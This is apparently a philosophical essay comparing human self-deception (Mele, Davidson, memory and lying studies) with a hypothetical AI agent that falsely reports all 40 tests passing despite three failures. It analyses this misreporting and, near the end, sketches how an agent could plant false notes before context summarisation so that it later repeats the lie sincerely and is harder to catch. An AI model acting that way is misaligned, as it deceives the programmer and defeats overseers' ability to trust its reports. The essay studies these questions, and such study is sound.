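Donald Davidson, whom Baghramian and Nicholson quote, noted that someone can read a newspaper on purpose and believe a false report in it without having deceived himself, because self-deception requires him to intend the deception. The agent wrote its false test report on purpose, but to deceive the programmer. If it later believes the report, it has not deceived itself by Davidson's standard. The closest human case is an official who forges her diary only to fool investigators, then forgets the forgery and believes the diary herself.

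### Self-deception without a plan

According to Mele, ordinary self-deception doesn't require intending to deceive oneself or having once known the truth. His typical examples are people who wrongly believe, against strong evidence, that their spouse is faithful or that their child doesn't use drugs. Their desire for the belief to be true affects how they look for evidence and interpret it.

One of his examples is Sam, who has long believed, with good reason, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Now she comes home late about two nights a week and often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A friend tells Sam that people have seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so her going out in public with Jones suggests she isn't having one. He is wrong, but he never knew the truth and never decided to deceive himself.

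Mele proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive himself into a new belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. He treats relevant evidence in a way that his motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
4. The evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief more strongly.

An experiment by Ziva Kunda (1987), which Mele describes, shows how motives can affect how people treat evidence. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease whose advanced stages were associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men, whom the article didn't threaten, showed a much smaller difference, slightly in the opposite direction. When Kunda presented the danger as fairly modest, the women who consumed a lot were as convinced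 as those who consumed little. The women who doubted the article may have looked harder for flaws in it or read it less carefully, but they could have done either without first believing it and then talking themselves out of it.

If wishes can bias beliefs like this, it is unclear why people accept so many unwelcome facts. Bermúdez and William Talbott argue that wishes bias some beliefs and not others because people intend to deceive themselves only in some cases. Mele replies with the example of Don, who thinks a journal was wrong to reject his article. Before submitting it, Don had wanted just as much to believe that it was ready, and the evidence was about as good, but he kept revising it for another week. Mele argues that if Don intended to deceive himself on only one of these occasions, something must explain why, and it might explain the bias without any such intention. For example,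 Don may have been more worried about submitting an unfinished article than about misjudging the referees.

Mele's later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, develops this into the idea that people test beliefs in a way that avoids costly mistakes. A simple version of the idea can be written as a threshold. Let A be the cost of believing p if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting p if it is true. If P is the probability of p, believing it has an expected cost of (1 − P)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of PR. Believing p is therefore the cheaper option when

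P > A / (A + R)

Suppose submitting an unfinished article would bother Don nine times as much as delaying a finished one. He then needs to be 90% sure the article is ready before he submits it. After the rejection, suppose that accepting an unfair decision as fair would bother him three times as much as dismissing a fair one. A probability of 25% is then enough for him to believe the decision was unfair. He doesn't have to calculate any of this or intend to deceive himself.

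### A third explanation of the false report

An agent might misread a log in a similar way. Suppose it notices the three failures but decides, with no support from the log, that those tests are probably unreliable and the software has effectively passed. If it reasons this way because the release depends on the result, its report is neither an ordinary lie nor an innocent mistake.

This possibility complicates the test of deleting the programmer's remark about the release. If the agent answers "three" without the remark, the pressure probably caused the false report. But the pressure could have caused either a lie or a motivated bias in how the agent interpreted the log, and the test doesn't show which.

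The agent's reasoning might help to distinguish them. Researchers could run the agent many times on the same log, with and without the remark, much as Kunda compared readers who had more or less at stake. If the agent dismissed the failures as unreliable more often when the release depended on them, this would suggest motivated bias. They could then keep the biased reasoning in the context, delete the remark and ask the agent how many tests fail. An answer of "none" would suggest that the bias can persist after the incentive is removed. This would show only that an incentive can distort how the agent handles evidence, not that the agent wants anything in the way Sam does.

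### Evidence of a hidden belief

Some psychologists have tried to show that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim had people listen to recordings of voices, including their own. Some said their own voice was someone else's, but their skin reacted as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Gur and Sackeim took this as evidence that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it wasn't.

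Mele objects that a bodily reaction may not show a belief, because the body might react to a voice that the person hasn't recognised, even unconsciously. Other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the reaction may only show that a voice is familiar.

Similar objections apply to truth probes in language models. If a probe still recovers the three failures while the agent keeps reporting 40 passes, this is not enough to show that the agent holds both beliefs.

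### What lying does to memory

In the diary case, someone lies and then happens to forget. Psychologists have studied whether lying can also affect memory directly. Their results depend on the kind of lie and don't show that liars generally come to believe what they say.

Much of this research relies on source monitoring, the judgement of where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson and colleagues proposed in 1993 that people judge this partly from what the memory is like. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds, feelings and details of the setting, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of thinking. Someone who vividly imagines an event may therefore later mistake it for a real one.

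*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people have to make up answers. In the first of these, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza (1998) showed children and college students nine minutes of a film, then asked them questions, some of which were about things that weren't in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain. Later, they were asked whether they had seen particular details in the film or only talked about them in the interview. People who had been made to guess sometimes remembered seeing details they had invented, and this happened much more often to the children than to the students. A later study found the effect in children aged 6 to 8 but not in older children or students.

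Whole events seem to take longer to become false memories. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) showed people a film scene in which a camp counsellor loses her balance and falls. The researchers then told participants that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank and say who was responsible. Participants showed little sign of false memories a week later, but after eight weeks they remembered the invented prank as part of the film.

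The listener's reaction also matters. In some experiments, the interviewer responded to an invented answer with either "That's right" or a neutral "OK". A week later, people who had been told "That's right" had more false memories and were more confident in them. This gives some support to Arendt's idea that a liar can come to believe his lie because others do. But the interviewer seemed to know the right answer, whereas the townspeople in her story knew only what the sentry had told them.

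When Riesthuis and colleagues combined the laboratory studies, they found that making people invent answers led to false memories. People formed even more false memories when they gave answers despite being free to say "I don't know". Inventing something freely might have a stronger effect, but people who choose to answer may also have partly believed their answer from the start.

The effect appeared mainly in experiments that compared different items for the same person, and Riesthuis and colleagues warn that the questions may cause it. For example, if an interviewer asks what logo was on a suspect's plain shirt, a person may later remember a logo because the question implied there was one, not because he made up an answer.

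We also learn little about lying itself from these experiments, because the participants had to guess and usually had no reason to deceive anyone. Like models with forced answers, they gave a false answer because someone else made them, although they chose the words themselves.

Danielle Polage's experiments are closer to ordinary lying. She asked people to tell convincing stories about childhood events that hadn't happened to them. In a 2004 study, people on average became more confident afterwards that the events hadn't happened, although a minority became less confident. She called the more common result fabrication deflation. This may be because inventing a story takes effort, and people who remember the effort can recognise the story as an invention. In a 2012 study, Polage found that people with poorer source monitoring were more likely to come to believe their inventions.

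Falsely denying something can affect memory differently from making up a story, because there is no invented story to mistake for a memory. Henry Otgaar and colleagues have found that people who falsely deny having seen something may later forget that they discussed it with the interviewer. They usually remember what they saw much better than they remember the conversation. In such cases, lying makes people forget part of the conversation in which they lied, but it doesn't make them believe the lie.

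Other studies have tested whether people temporarily lose access to the truth while deceiving someone important. *Adaptive malleability of memory* describes experiments in which people had to hide studied words from someone of high or low status. In a similar experiment in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, people who deceived a high-status person recalled fewer of the words they were lying about on the first memory test than people who deceived a low-status person. Both groups recalled the other words about equally well.

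*Adaptive malleability of memory* distinguishes three kinds of memory: those that come to mind without effort, those that people deliberately retrieve, and those that affect behaviour without coming to mind. The listener's status affected only the first kind. The paper interprets this as a temporary memory loss that keeps the truth from both the liar and the listener.

This interpretation fits the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. Someone who doesn't know that he is lying won't give himself away by looking nervous. But Mele points out that an unconscious belief in the truth might also make someone look nervous. If unconscious memory of the truth remains intact, as the study suggests, the deceiver might still give himself away. And even if people remember less while deceiving a high-status listener, someone can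 fail to recall a word without believing that he never saw it.

### The agent compared with people

The table compares Ike and Sam with an agent that has lied about its tests. The last column describes the agent after the software has removed both the log and the reasoning in which it decided to lie.

| | Ike and his diary | Sam and his wife | Agent that still has the log | Agent without the log or its reasoning |
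|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | To deceive himself | None needed | To deceive the programmer | The same, but no record of it remains |
| Motive | To play a trick on himself | He wants Sally to be faithful | A clean result allows the release | The same, if the remark about the release remains |
| Forgetting | Gradual, and part of his plan | None needed | None | Sudden, and caused by the software |
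| Trust in the record | He trusts his diary | He trusts his own interpretation | It can check the report against the log | It has no reason to doubt the report |
| Contrary knowledge | He has forgotten it | He has the evidence but explains it away | The log is in the context | Gone, unless the log exists elsewhere |
| Lasting storage | His memory and the diary | His memory | The saved conversation | The shortened context, and perhaps a memory file |

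The main difference between Ike and an agent with a full context is that the agent's lie appears next to the evidence against it. Ike's trick would probably have failed if he had written on the opposite page that he had said nothing clever in class. The agent's log doesn't fade, and writing the false report doesn't change it. In people, an invention can gain vivid details and become harder to distinguish from a real memory. The invented prank took weeks to become a false memory, but time alone has no effect on the agent.

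An agent that relies on its false report while the log is still available is more like Sam, because it has the evidence but gives it too little weight. But it may have no motive for this and might just tend to follow its own earlier text, as the models in several experiments did. Mele calls unmotivated biases "cold", and one of his examples is the tendency to give too much weight to vivid information. He thinks a cold bias can contribute to self-deception only if a motive triggers it. The agent's tendency to continue its own text would also be an autonomous means in Johnston's sense, like the atheist's tendency to believe what she practises. Unlike the atheist, though, the agent hasn't adopted it in order to change its beliefs.

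The diary case fits better once something has disappeared from the context. Losing the log is like the official forgetting what she did, and losing the reasoning is like her forgetting that she forged the evidence. If a chat template removes only the reasoning, the agent can still discover from the log that its report is false. If a summary leaves out the log as well, both kinds of forgetting have occurred. The reasoning may also matter because it shows that the report was invented, as the effort of inventing a story might in Polage's experiments.

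A summary can also remove the source of a claim. In the full conversation, markers show that the agent wrote the report and the test program produced the log, so the agent doesn't have to infer the sources from the content. If the summary replaces "The agent reported that all 40 tests pass" with "All 40 tests pass", the agent can no longer tell whether the claim came from the test program or from its own earlier statement. People make a similar mistake when they remember a claim but forget where it came from. But the agent's mistake comes from information missing from the summary rather than from misjudging the source.

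The comparison with Ike doesn't extend to lies about things a model learned in training. That knowledge is in the model's weights, so it remains even when the software removes text from the context. Ike has only his memory of that day in class to protect him from his trick.

Even after losing the log, the agent lacks Ike's intention, since it neither meant to deceive itself nor arranged to forget. It also doesn't meet all of Mele's conditions for ordinary self-deception, because its remaining evidence supports the false count. Mele doesn't think this condition is always necessary, because people can also deceive themselves by avoiding unwelcome evidence. But the software removed the log, probably to save space, so the agent didn't avoid it.

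An agent could in principle carry out a real memory-exploiting stratagem. If it knew that the software would soon replace the conversation with the agent's own notes, it could put the false count in the notes and leave out the failures. It would then later repeat the count sincerely. This could be useful for the reason Trivers gave, that a sincere agent is harder to catch. Min and Chen found unsupported entries in agents' summaries, but these were probably not deliberate, so they are not evidence that agents do this.

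If a new conversation reads the notes, the objection about deceiving a later self is stronger. Ike is clearly one person throughout, but the agent that reads the notes may be a different agent from the one that wrote them. If so, the first agent has deceived the second rather than itself.
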